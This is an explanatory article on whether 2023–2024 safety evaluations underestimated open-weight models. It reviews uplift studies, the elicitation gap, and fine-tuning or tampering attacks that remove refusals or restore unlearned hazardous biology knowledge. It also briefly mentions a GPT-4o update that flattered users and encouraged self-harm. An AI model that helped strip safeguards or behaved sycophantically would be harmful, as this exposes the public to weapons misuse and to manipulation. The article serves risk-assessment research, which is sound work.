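# Did Safety Tests Before 2025 Underestimate Open-Weight AI Models?

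## What would count as underestimating an open model?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights (the billions of numbers set during training) are available for anyone to download, run and alter. Examples include Meta's Llama models and those of the Chinese company DeepSeek. In 2023 and 2024, companies, government institutes and academics tested whether AI models could help a person make a biological or chemical weapon or carry out a cyberattack. Most testers found that the models gave little or no help beyond what the internet already offers. Critics say these results underestimate open-weight models in particular, because people who download the weights can do things with them that the testers did not try. Whether the critics are right depends partly on measurements and partly on what "underestimate" means, since a tester can get a model's score wrong and still reach the right conclusion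 about its danger.

### From training to release

Developers build a large language model in stages. In pre-training, they feed it billions or trillions of examples of text and other material. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The resulting base model has absorbed a great deal of information but doesn't reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Developers then use post-training to teach it to do both. Much of post-training is fine-tuning, or further training on a smaller and more carefully chosen set of examples. Developers also reward the model for answers that people prefer.

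Post-training produces the chat version that most people use. It includes refusal training, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests. The chat version differs from the base model more in behavior than in knowledge. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that models learn most of their core knowledge during pre-training. For testing, developers sometimes make a helpful-only version, which answers without refusing. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes one that OpenAI made from its open-weight model gpt-oss. It refused almost no unsafe requests and could keep its scores on general benchmarks.

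A model on its own only turns input into output. Developers write software around it, called a scaffold, so that it can plan, search the web, run commands, read the results and try again. Bengio and colleagues make the same distinction between GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a system that combines models with a chat window, web access and content filters.

With a closed model, the company keeps the weights on its own servers and controls this surrounding system. It can filter requests, watch for abuse and close accounts. With an open-weight model the user controls all of it, and can simply leave the filters out. (Many people call such models "open source", although most releases include neither the training data nor the full training code.)

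### Uplift studies and capability benchmarks

Testers have two main ways to find out whether a model is dangerous. One is an uplift study, which is an experiment on people. One group attempts a task using only the internet, another uses the internet and the model, and the researchers compare the results. This comes close to measuring the danger directly, but it is slow and expensive, and the results depend on who took part, how much time they had and which version of the model they used.

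A capability benchmark tests the model itself on a fixed set of tasks and scores the results. In computer security, the usual task is a capture-the-flag exercise, or CTF, in which the model must break into a practice system and find a hidden string of text. In biology, testers mostly use proxy benchmarks, which are harmless questions whose answers they take to indicate a dangerous ability, such as spotting the mistake in an ordinary laboratory protocol. The safety-trained model refused a substantial number of questions on only one of the four biology benchmarks that Wallace and colleagues ran themselves, because most of the questions did not look harmful. How much refusals lower a score therefore depends on the benchmark as well as the model.

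Marginal risk is the risk a model adds beyond what the internet and existing models already allow. An uplift study includes the internet as a point of comparison, but a benchmark does not, so a tester who uses a benchmark to estimate marginal risk has to make that comparison separately.

### Why a test gives only a lower bound

In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) treat a model's success on a capture-the-flag (CTF) challenge as conclusive evidence that it can solve that challenge, and a failure as weak evidence that it can't. The model may succeed after more training, or with a better scaffold or a new way of prompting. Trying to get the best performance out of a model is called elicitation, and nobody has a principled method for telling when a tester has achieved it.

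*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument for open-weight models. Most safety testers look for prompts that bring out harmful behaviour. The worst behaviour they find is only a lower bound on the worst the model could produce, because nobody can try every prompt. There are more possible strings of 20 tokens (the word fragments a model reads) than particles in the known universe. Anyone who has the weights can also change the model itself, and testers who only write prompts have not examined that possibility.

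Che and colleagues showed how much the results of the two kinds of test can differ. They used eight published "unlearning" methods to suppress a small Llama 3 chat model's knowledge of hazardous biology. Together with one existing model, this gave them 65 versions to test. They then tried to restore the knowledge with five kinds of prompt attack and six kinds of tampering, and measured the result on a multiple-choice biology benchmark. The unlearning method that best balanced forgetting against general usefulness reduced accuracy from 70 percent to 26 percent, about what guessing would give. The best prompt attack raised it only to 28 percent, while the best tampering attack raised it to 66 percent. For 64 of the 65 versions, the stronger of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best prompt attack, and none of the fine-tuning took more than 16 training steps.

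A tester who used only prompts would have concluded that the knowledge was gone. But Che and colleagues had hidden it deliberately, so the gap between prompting and tampering was larger than an ordinary release would show. On the original chat model, before any unlearning, the best prompt attack raised the score from 70 to 75 percent, and the best tampering attack raised it only to 71. Light tampering recovered knowledge that training had suppressed, so it had little effect where little was suppressed. All the models were derived from a single model of modest size, so the figures may not carry over to others.

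A tester who fine-tunes a model has tried some further methods out of very many, so a test with tampering gives a better lower bound on what someone could extract. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, says that simulated tampering gives "tighter upper bounds". Taken strictly, that is too strong, because the result is an upper bound only for attackers who can do no more than the tester did.

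Barnett and Thiergart point out that, for misuse, evaluators need not find everything a model could do, only what human attackers could get out of it. With a closed model, evaluators have an advantage because they may have a version without safety training and the right to fine-tune it, while attackers have only a chat window. Publishing the weights gives attackers roughly the same access as evaluators.

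Releasing a model's weights also removes the chance to correct a mistake. Casper and colleagues compare two releases by OpenAI. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model, then went back to the old version after outsiders found that the new one flattered users and encouraged self-harm. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss, whose larger version people were downloading more than three million times a month. Hosting sites can take a model down, which stops casual users, but copies remain. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that after a model is widely deployed with little elicitation, someone may discover a technique that shows its safeguards were too weak. The developer of a closed model can then add safeguards, but an open model's pre-release test has to remain valid for as long as anyone keeps a copy.

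Developers have seldom tested open models this way. Che and colleagues note that Meta's reported safety testing of Llama 2 and Llama 3 included no tampering. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing it with adversarial fine-tuning before release. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. One family met all four evaluation practices the paper proposes, and most met none.

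### The elicitation gap

That a score is a lower bound does not tell anyone how far below the truth it lies. For that the attacker needs a budget. With unlimited money an attacker could train a new model from nothing, and the old one would hardly matter. Let S(m) be the score a model reaches under method m, let c(m) be the cost of that method, and let t be the method the testers used. The elicitation gap at budget B is then

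G(B) = max { S(m) : c(m) ≤ B } − S(t)

or, in words, the best score reachable with any method costing at most B, minus the score under the test's method. The gap can only grow or stay level as B rises. If the testers' method itself costs no more than B, the gap cannot be negative. If the testers spent more than B, it can be, and then the test has overstated what that attacker could do.

Earlier work contains versions of this idea. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) links the term to the evaluation groups Apollo Research and METR and the UK's AI Security Institute. It argues that a claim about a model's ability, without an account of how testers elicited it, is really a claim about a testing configuration. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025) applies nearly the same formula to hacking exercises, picking the best-performing set-up within a given computing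 budget. Google DeepMind's document bases the budget on what "a motivated bad actor would carry out", but acknowledges that nobody knows how much effort that implies.

Tse and colleagues offer a rough scale for B:

- Ordinary users leave the weights alone and rely on published tricks.
- Skilled developers have a single server and public fine-tuning tools.
- Professional teams can retrain a model fully and build agents around it.
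- Well-resourced actors have money, data and expertise comparable to those of a model developer.

The tiers are not independent, because once a professional team has removed a model's refusals and uploaded the result, an ordinary user can download it. A method that was expensive for the first person can cost the next person almost nothing, so c(m) may fall sharply after release.

The gap has four sources. The first is *willingness*, since a model loses points when it refuses to answer. The released gpt-oss scored 0.0 on one set of written biology questions because it declined to answer them, so the score doesn't measure its knowledge of biology. The second is *skill*, which is what further training on the subject adds. The third is *tools*, meaning what a scaffold adds, including the chance to try again. Testers measure the benefit of repeated tries with pass@k, the probability that at least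 one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds one time in ten, independently of the others, pass@10 is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. Repeated tries help only a person who can recognise the successful attempt, which is easy with a hidden string of text but hard with a laboratory protocol. The fourth is the *user's expertise*, which means knowing what to ask, how to break up a problem and when an answer is wrong.

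The four cannot simply be added together. A hypothetical model might score 30 as released, 36 with its refusals removed, 32 with tools, and 42 with both. In that case, tools add 2 points before the refusals are removed and 6 points after. Testers who report how much tools add therefore need to state what they had already done. Gringras and Salahshoor show how small shortfalls can build up. If a test has nine independent settings and each captures 95 percent of what is attainable, the test captures 63 percent overall. They note that real settings are not independent and that one can make up for another.

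Willingness and skill are also harder to separate than the names suggest. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, distinguish failing to bring out an ability the model already has from gains due to tools, scaffolds or training runs large enough to teach it something new. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) adds that one often cannot tell which has happened, and that testers may credit a model with an ability it learned during the test. An attacker has no reason to care about the difference, so whatever fits within B counts towards the gap. The distinction does matter for marginal risk, because if the same training would have taught any comparable model the same skill, releasing this one added little risk.

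### A low score and a wrong verdict

Suppose testers give an open-weight model a score of 30 on some dangerous skill, but an attacker with a realistic budget could raise it to 45. The test underestimated the model by 15 points. Whether the verdict was also wrong depends on the score at which the model counts as dangerous. If that threshold is 40, the testers called a dangerous model safe. If it is 60, they were right to call it safe, because 45 is still below the threshold. In general, a verdict of "safe" is wrong when the underestimate is at least as large as the difference between the tested score and the threshold.

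| Danger threshold | Margin above the tested 30 | Elicitation gap | Was "safe" correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10 | 15 | No |
| 60 | 30 | 15 | Yes |

Whether a verdict is wrong also depends on the attacker's budget. Suppose the danger threshold is 40, and an attacker can raise the model's score to 45 with a million dollars but only to 38 with a thousand. A verdict that the model is below the threshold would then be right for the attacker with a thousand dollars but wrong for the one with a million. Scores can also rise without changing the verdict, as in OpenAI's work on gpt-oss. Malicious fine-tuning raised several biology scores, but the company still judged the model to be below its "High" danger level.

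Real thresholds are seldom numbers. For biology, "High" means that a model could give novices meaningful help, beyond what they already have, in creating known biological threats, and someone has to judge which benchmark scores correspond to that. Tse and colleagues recommend treating an open-weight model as having crossed a threshold at a lower as-released score than a closed one. In the example, if the threshold for extracted ability is 60 and the expected gap is 15, the threshold for the as-released score would be 45. A developer who measures extracted ability and also lowers the threshold by 15 points has counted the gap twice, though Tse and colleagues have other reasons for caution, such as that nobody can monitor use after release.

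A verdict about marginal risk requires the same care in testing the models used for comparison. Raising one model's score from 30 to 45 adds little marginal risk if people could already download another that scores 45. But the other model's published score may also be an underestimate. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they fine-tuned gpt-oss for harm but did not do the same to the open-weight models they compared it with. Bengio and colleagues caution that a series of releases, each with an acceptable marginal risk, can add up to a large increase in risk.

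Scores can also overstate what a model can do. If a benchmark's questions and answers have leaked into the training data, the model may be reproducing answers from that data instead of solving the problems. Multiple-choice questions let a model pick an answer by recognition or elimination when it could not have produced that answer itself. Exams also leave out much of the work. After its extra training, gpt-oss did very well on written biology questions but was still worse than human experts at finding faults in laboratory protocols. Bengio and colleagues describe a general "evaluation gap", in which systems do well in controlled tests but worse in real conditions. A single result can contain both underestimation and overestimation. If leaked answers account for 8 of the 45 points in the example, the attacker's model should have scored 37. The testers who called it safe at a threshold of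 40 were then right, even though their own score was too low, because the benchmark overstated the model's ability.

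## What did the tests of 2023 and 2024 actually do?

The critics' complaint about omitted steps is true of only some tests. Of the eight main tests described below, three used a model that did not refuse harmful requests, and in one of those three the researchers also trained the model on relevant scientific papers. In another test, Meta gave people web search, a library of papers and software for calculations. But none of the eight clearly compared people using an altered open-weight model with people using only the internet, which would have been the most direct measure of the risk such a model adds.

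### Studies without an internet-only group

The earliest test was a one-hour class exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), described in *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023). Three groups of three or four non-scientists asked chatbots how someone might cause a pandemic. They could use GPT-4 (for up to 25 questions), GPT-3.5, Bing, Google's Bard and several open models. The chatbots named four viruses that scientists regard as possible pandemic threats and pointed the groups to published research on them. Most answers came without resistance. Two groups got past occasional refusals with tricks they found online, and the third met no refusals.

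Soice and colleagues called this a qualitative exercise and said they had not kept detailed records or repeated their prompts. They had no comparison group. Participants could also use search engines on their own devices, so nobody can tell which discoveries depended on a chatbot. Soice and colleagues acknowledged that chatbots could not yet take a non-expert through the whole process, though they attributed this mainly to how little public information exists about which viruses would cause a pandemic.

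A few months later, an overlapping team ran the only one of these studies that focused on an altered open-weight model. In *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*, Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023) asked 17 people, from complete non-experts to graduate students in synthetic biology, to find out how someone could obtain the 1918 influenza virus. Participants had one to three hours to question two versions of Meta's Llama 2 70B side by side. One was the ordinary chat version, which the researchers confusingly called "Base". Outside developers had already trained the other to stop refusing, at a cost of about $200, and Gopal and colleagues trained it further on virology papers for about $20. They estimated that renting the computers to train Llama 2 from scratch would have cost $3 million to $6 million.

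The chat version almost always refused, while the altered version nearly always tried to answer. All but one of the participants found the altered version much more helpful. None obtained everything they would have needed, although one came close. The researchers asked the altered model for whatever participants had missed, and it could supply the answer each time. So participants fell short partly because they did not know what to ask. They also lost much time to invented citations and false facts, which an expert would have ignored. The extra training on virology made no noticeable difference.

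Gopal and colleagues found a larger difference between the chat model and the altered version than a real attacker would have. They told participants to announce that they meant to kill people, and 11 of the 17 did so consistently. The researchers wanted to imitate a future model with near-perfect safeguards, and openly murderous requests were the surest way to make the existing chat model refuse. A real attacker would hide the purpose. In their own trials, the researchers found that the chat model had the same knowledge as the altered version, and they could extract it with laborious prompting. The experiment therefore shows that removing refusals was cheap and saved users effort, but without an internet-only group, it can't show how much the altered model added to a search engine.

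The anonymous blogger 1a3orn made this the centre of a long critique, *Propaganda or Science*. 1a3orn followed up every source on biological risk in a policy paper about open models from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. For each source, 1a3orn asked whether the model could provide information that people could not easily get elsewhere, and whether a lack of information, rather than a lack of materials or laboratory skill, was what stopped people from making biological weapons. 1a3orn concluded that most of the evidence rested on the MIT class exercise, and that the Llama 2 study continued the same pattern of advocacy.

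The best evidence 1a3orn found came from the AI company Anthropic, whose outside experts had spent more than 150 hours trying to get dangerous biological information from its models. Anthropic did not publish the data, but it concluded that models without safeguards could help an attacker work faster than with the internet alone, and that the effect was probably small but growing.

People close to the Llama 2 study accepted much of the criticism. In the comments on *Propaganda or Science*, an employee of SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation where several of the researchers worked, agreed that none of the papers demonstrated that existing models increased the risk, and hoped for a new version with a control group. One of the study's authors also conceded that a search-only group would have made it much more rigorous, but stood by the argument about future, more capable models. In their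 paper, Gopal and colleagues argued that models are useful because they make information quicker and easier to use, even when all of it is available elsewhere. That is plausible, but they could have measured the effect by timing a group that used only a search engine.

### Studies with an internet-only group

RAND, an American research organisation, supplied the missing comparison in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024). It asked teams of three researchers to play attackers and write a plan for a biological attack. In each of four scenarios, one team had only the internet, one had the internet and a model called LLM A, and one had the internet and a model called LLM B. Teams usually included a strategist, someone with experience in biology and someone who knew how to use language models. Each member could spend up to 80 hours on the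 task over seven weeks, far longer than in any of the other studies.

The teams reached the models through a chat window and received written guidance on prompting and on jailbreaking, which means wording requests so that a model answers what it would otherwise refuse. Nobody fine-tuned the models. Mouton and colleagues did not name them, and said only that the results applied to models as of summer 2023. (A later review by Amazon researchers, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, gives the model as GPT-4, which the RAND report does not support.)

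Experts in biology and security scored each plan from 1, for unworkable, to 9, for flawless. If B is the score for biological feasibility and O the score for operational feasibility, the plan's viability was

V = √(B × O)

A plan that was weak in either biology or operations therefore scored poorly overall. One team with LLM A received 1.25 for biology and 4.50 for operations, which gave it a viability score of 2.37. A simple average would have been 2.88.

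The four internet-only teams averaged 3.52, and the eight ordinary teams with a model averaged 3.30. If access to a model had no effect, a difference at least this large would arise about 64 percent of the time (p = 0.64). But with only twelve teams, the study could have missed a moderate benefit. The published figures imply a 95 percent confidence interval from about 1.2 points worse with a model to about 0.8 points better. Even a 0.8-point gain would have raised the average plan only to about 4.3. The experts would have called a plan satisfactory at 7, a score no team reached.

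Refusals did hinder LLM A's users. In the chat logs, LLM A declined many detailed questions, especially about biology, and users went back to searching the web. The LLM A teams scored below the internet-only teams on biology in three of the four scenarios. On operations they scored higher in three and the same in the fourth. Refusals that hid something useful could explain this pattern, but with only four pairs of teams, so could chance. The results for LLM B are evidence against the first explanation. LLM B answered more readily, yet its teams scored lower still, with an average of 2.96. Users had to check its facts and draw out useful material a little at a time. One team reported getting the information it needed from LLM B and then received the lowest score of the twelve.

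Mouton and colleagues also tested users with different skills. Two extra teams had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or language models, and their plans ranked last and third from last among all fifteen. Since no similar team worked without a model, it's unclear whether the model helped them. Partway through the study, after seeing ordinary teams struggle with refusals, the researchers added a team that was skilled at jailbreaking but had no background in biology or operations. This team used LLM B and scored 5.24, the highest of all. Walsh (2024) pointed out in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that this was almost double the score of the ordinary teams using models in the same scenario.

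Mouton and colleagues examined the team's chat logs, spoke to its members and concluded that the result did not prove that expert prompting brings out much more. They attributed the strong biology score to careful reading of published research, and found that the plan's central tactics had not come from the model. The scoring was also more lenient. Four experts assessed this plan instead of eight, and they did not hold the formal discussion that had lowered the other teams' scores by more than half a point on average. Taking off half a point would leave the team at about 4.7, behind an ordinary team that scored 5.11. The result is a reason to test skilled users properly, with several teams and a matching group that has no model.

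OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) dealt with refusals more directly. The study recruited 50 people with doctorates in biology and 50 students, and compared those who had only the internet with those who also had GPT-4. The experts given GPT-4 used a research version that answered without refusing. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy, too small to be conclusive. GPT-4 was a closed model, so the study didn't test what someone could do with downloaded weights. But it does show that a company could run a human study without letting refusals decide the result, and that this one, in early 2024, found no large effect.

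Meta took more care over tools. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), its report on the Llama 3.1 models, describes a test in which two-person teams had six hours to write a plan for a chemical or biological attack. Some teams had no formal training, and others had some training and practical experience in science or operations. The control teams used only the internet. The others also had Llama 3 with web search, software that could run code and do calculations, and a system that retrieved passages from hundreds of relevant scientific papers Meta had loaded in advance. Specialists scored the plans for qualities such as scientific accuracy, detail and likelihood of success.

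Meta found no significant improvement from using Llama 3, even when it looked separately at the 70-billion- and 405-billion-parameter models, and at chemical and biological scenarios. It had run a preliminary study and a power analysis, which calculates how many participants a study needs to detect an effect of a given size. But its account of the study doesn't give the number of teams, the average scores, or the smallest effect the study could have detected. Readers can't calculate a confidence interval, as they can for RAND's study.

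Meta also did not state which version of Llama 3 the teams used. It referred only to "Llama 3 models", which could mean the released chat version or a helpful-only one. The difference matters a lot because the search tools and the library of papers would have been of limited use if the model declined to discuss them.

*CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) gives more detail on Meta's other human study, which was about hacking. Half of the 62 participants, all Meta employees, were experts in offensive security, and the other half had technical jobs but no such expertise. Each spent an hour on a practice hacking challenge with only the internet, then an hour on another of similar difficulty with the internet and Llama 3 405B in a chat window. The researchers counted how many phases of the attack each person completed, from exploring the network to gaining greater control over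 the target machine.

With the model, novices completed 22 percent more phases and saved about nine minutes per phase. Experts completed 6 percent fewer phases and saved less than two minutes per phase. Neither difference in completion was statistically significant, and no novice finished a whole challenge. Wan and colleagues concluded that any benefit to novices was marginal and inconsistent, and warned that people's results varied so much that the study could detect only large effects. A 22 percent rise would matter if it were real, but the study could not establish whether it was.

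The result is harder to interpret because everyone worked without the model first, so people may have done better in the second hour simply because they had practised. But some were short of time by then, and some waited for the model's long answers to finish so that they could leave complete records for the researchers. Both would have made Llama 3 seem less useful than it was. Having half the participants start with the model would have helped to separate the effect of practice from that of the model.

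### Tests of the model on its own

Meta also tested Llama 3 without human users. One test covered spear-phishing, in which an attacker writes personal messages to trick a particular person into, say, opening a harmful file. Llama 3 held conversations with another language model that played the victims, and a judging model rated 250 conversations for each model tested. Four people also rated a sample of ten from 1 to 5. The four people's average ratings were 2.90 for GPT-4 Turbo, 2.62 for Llama 3 405B and 1.53 for the open-weight Mixtral 8x22B.

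Wan and colleagues used helpful-only versions of Llama 3 for this test, explaining that they did not want to confuse what the model could do with how well its safety training worked. Critics of the early tests reasoned the same way. Using these versions ruled out refusals as an explanation for Llama's middling score. The test's main weakness was that a language model played the victim, and it may not behave like a person.

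In another test, the 70B and 405B Llama 3 models acted as autonomous hackers. Each controlled one computer and tried to break into another, which ran Windows and had known weaknesses. In this basic scaffold, the model issued a command, read the output and chose the next command. The models were good at finding open ports and services on the target but failed every time they tried to exploit a weakness. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports 20 runs for the 70B model and 23 for the 405B, but Wan and colleagues report a total of 85.

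If the 405B model failed in all 23 runs, its true success rate could still have been as high as about 12 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. At that rate, an attacker who tried ten times would have about a 72 percent chance of succeeding at least once. The models consistently failed at the same stage, which suggests that the real rate was much lower. But an attacker can run a downloaded model hundreds of times for little money, so a small number of failed runs is weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

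Wan and colleagues themselves reported the limitations that critics point to in their test. They had not tried advanced prompting methods, such as having the model reason step by step or plan before acting. They also noted that a user might get better results by spending more time on prompts, fine-tuning the model, letting it look things up in documents or putting it inside an agent framework.

Another set of tests measured whether models could find and exploit flaws in very small programs. Llama 3 405B scored 22 percent higher than GPT-4 Turbo. The models had to answer a single prompt without tools. Wan and colleagues cited earlier work by Google showing that tools and a better scaffold raised scores on such tasks, but they left testing with these for future research.

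### Which steps the testers took

| Test | Model and version | Tools | Fine-tuning | People | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soice and colleagues | GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Bing, Bard and several open models | Chat and web search | None by the testers | 9 to 12 non-scientists, 1 hour | None | Chatbots named four viruses and relevant research |
| Gopal and colleagues | Llama 2 70B, chat and altered versions | Chat and web search | Refusals removed; virology papers added | 17, from non-experts to graduate students, 1–3 hours | Chat version against altered version | Nobody obtained all the information; one came close |
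| Mouton and colleagues | Two unnamed models that sometimes refused | Chat and internet | None | 45 people in 15 teams, up to 80 hours each | Internet only | No significant difference |
| OpenAI | GPT-4, in a non-refusing version for experts | Chat and internet | None on the subject reported | 50 biologists with doctorates, 50 students | Internet only | At most mild uplift, inconclusive |
| Meta, chemical and biological | Llama 3 70B and 405B, version not stated | Web search, retrieved papers, code execution | None reported | Two-person teams of low or moderate skill, number not stated, 6 hours | Internet only | No significant uplift |
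| Meta, hacking with volunteers | Llama 3 405B, version not stated | Chat and internet | None reported | 31 novices, 31 experts, 1 hour per stage | Same people, first without the model | No significant uplift |
| Meta, autonomous attack | Llama 3 70B and 405B, version not stated | Command line in a simple loop | None | None | Other models | No successful exploit |
| Meta, phishing | Llama 3, helpful-only | Conversation with a simulated victim | None on the task reported | None as users; 4 raters | GPT-4 Turbo, Qwen 2 and Mixtral | Moderately persuasive, below GPT-4 Turbo |

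Testers skipped training the model for the task more often than any other step. Only Gopal and colleagues reported doing it, with $20 worth of computing and a model that was weak by later standards, and they noticed no improvement. One cheap attempt is little evidence of what a more determined effort would have added. Testers dealt with refusals in some studies, but left them in place or did not mention them in others. The tools in Meta's chemical and biological study compare well with those in any other study from the period, but Meta's autonomous hacking test was basic.

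The Center for AI Policy's *Meta Conducts Limited Safety Testing of Llama 3.1* (2024) made the best-known version of the critics' complaint three days after Meta released Llama 3.1. The Center, an American advocacy group that had drafted its own AI legislation, wrote that Meta had run "a closed-source safety test on an open-source AI system". It said that "as far as we can tell" from the technical report, Meta had tested only the safest version of Llama 3.1. It also said that others had removed Llama 2's safeguards for $200, and that it saw no evidence that Meta had tested whether the new model could help with biological weapons once its safeguards were gone.

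The charge is not true of all of Meta's tests, since the phishing test used helpful-only models. The mistake is understandable, because the main Llama 3 report describes that test without mentioning which version of the model was used. That detail appears in a separate cybersecurity paper that Meta published on the same day.

The narrower claim about biological weapons has held up better. Meta had a helpful-only version of Llama 3, and at least some of its researchers understood why it was the right one to test. They may also have used it for the chemical and biological study, but Meta did not say so, and it described no attempt to remove the released model's safeguards or train it on the subject. The Center was justified in saying that it saw no evidence of such a test. It had no basis for concluding that the teams used the safest version, and it rightly hedged.

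In the cybersecurity paper, Wan and colleagues present several results under the heading of risk "without guardrail mitigations". By guardrails they mean separate programs such as Llama Guard, which screens a model's inputs and outputs. A model running without Llama Guard may still have all its refusal training, so the heading does not establish that the volunteers or the autonomous hacking test used a helpful-only version.

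Meta also used a red team, specialists who try to make a model misbehave. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* explains that the team focused on attacks through prompts because these were closer to what would happen in the real world. That was a poor assumption about a model whose weights Meta was about to publish, and the Llama 2 study had already used a version with its refusals removed.

### Open models with less testing

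Meta tested its open models more thoroughly for these dangers than most other developers did. Google's 2024 report on Gemma 2, a family of smaller open-weight models, describes tests using multiple-choice questions on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards, and capture-the-flag hacking challenges. Google judged the models' hazardous knowledge to be low. The largest model solved a fair number of the easier hacking challenges but made little progress on the harder ones. Google ran these tests on the instruction-tuned models and reported no study comparing people using Gemma with people using the internet.

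The Chinese developers disclosed less. The technical reports for Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and for DeepSeek-V3, both from December 2024, list many results in mathematics, programming and general knowledge, but none for help with biological or chemical weapons or for carrying out cyberattacks. The companies may have run such tests privately. But they published no estimate of these dangers, so it makes little sense to say, from the public record, that their tests underestimated them. The lack of a bad result is also not a sign that the models were safe, particularly as DeepSeek-V3 was among the most capable open-weight models of its time.

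### From "no significant uplift" to "low risk"

After a chemical and biological study whose results it checked with specialists, Meta assessed the risk that releasing Llama 3 would make such attacks more likely as low. Wan and colleagues likewise judged the risk of autonomous cyberattacks to be low because the models had shown very limited ability. Both conclusions were about releasing models for anyone to download, but the tests involved no fine-tuning for the task. Wan and colleagues had just listed several methods that might have produced a better attacker. Their conclusion may still have been right, since Llama 3 was failing at an early stage of the attack and might have needed a great deal of help, though the test did not measure how much.

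For phishing, Wan and colleagues argued from marginal risk that Llama 3 was unlikely to pose a greater danger than models people could already use, such as GPT-4 Turbo and Qwen 2. This argument is stronger than the one about hacking, because the Llama models in this test did not refuse and still scored lower. It is incomplete, though, because OpenAI could monitor GPT-4 Turbo for misuse, while Wan and colleagues could only recommend that companies hosting Llama 3 monitor its use and deploy Llama Guard.

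Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, reviewed the published evidence on biology and concluded that existing language models posed no immediate risk. They stressed, as 1a3orn had, that an attacker needs more than information and would still have to obtain materials and equipment, do difficult laboratory work and release the result. They knew of no study linking a model's answers to success at those stages. If a lack of laboratory skill holds attackers back, even a large underestimate of a model's knowledge might not change the conclusion.

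Peppin and colleagues' summary of the human studies covers the MIT class exercise, the RAND and OpenAI studies, and Anthropic's study of its closed model Claude 3, which reported "minor uplift" without full details. It leaves out the altered Llama 2 and Meta's study of Llama 3, so the conclusion about "current" models rests mostly on closed or unnamed ones. Peppin and colleagues also wrote that every study with an internet comparison had found a non-significant increase in risk. But RAND found a slight decrease, and Peppin and colleagues themselves recorded the significance of Anthropic's result as unclear. They were more careful about the quality of the evidence, which they described as immature and often poorly documented.

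Mouton and colleagues concluded that the models of 2023 could not help plan a biological attack, which is more than a study of twelve teams can establish. In the same report, they said that they had not measured how far the models were from being useful, and that two of the possible reasons for their result, unsuitable participants and a limited study design, could have hidden a real danger.

The US government took a more cautious position in July 2024, a week after Meta released Llama 3.1. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Department of Commerce, published a report on models with widely available weights. It compared their risks with those of closed models and existing technology, and found too little evidence either to justify restricting them or to rule out restrictions in the future. This was a weaker claim than Meta's and fits the early studies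 better, because inconclusive results can be a reason not to act without being proof of safety. The agency recommended that the government keep collecting evidence about open-weight models, decide in advance which signs of danger would matter, and be ready to restrict access if those signs appeared.

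## How much did refusals hide?

Removing refusals is the omitted step whose effect is easiest to measure, because researchers can question a model before and after. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, did this for eleven open-weight models from 2024. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) reports that refusals hid almost none of the models' knowledge, but often made a large difference to whether the models would answer open requests for help with a weapon. How much refusals distorted an early test therefore depends on the kind of question the testers asked.

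### The Safety Gap study

Dombrowski and colleagues tested six of Meta's Llama 3 models, with 1 billion to 405 billion weights, and five of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 billion to 72 billion. They measured knowledge and willingness separately.

They tested knowledge with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a benchmark of nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. The questions are harmless enough that models rarely refuse to answer them. To keep any refusals from lowering the score, the researchers ignored the model's written answer and checked which of the four letters, A to D, it gave the highest probability as its first word. This gave them an answer to mark even when the model was about to refuse.

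To measure willingness, the researchers had a language model write 1,111 openly harmful questions about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks. An automated grader then judged whether each model complied or refused. The grader did not check the answers against a key, and the researchers did not publish one because it could itself be dangerous.

They then removed the refusals, with either a little further training or a direct edit to the weights, and repeated both measurements. Accuracy on the biology questions rose with model size, from 57 percent for the smallest Llama model to 85 percent for the largest. Removing refusals changed the Llama scores by at most one percentage point. The largest change was in the smallest Qwen model, whose score fell from 51 to 45 percent after the extra training.

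Compliance changed far more. Before the alteration, four of the six Llama models answered 3 percent or less of the harmful biology questions. Afterwards, they answered between 58 and 98 percent, depending on the model and the method. The other two Llama models, which have 70 billion weights, already answered 18 and 39 percent before the alteration, and the Qwen models answered between 20 and 75 percent.

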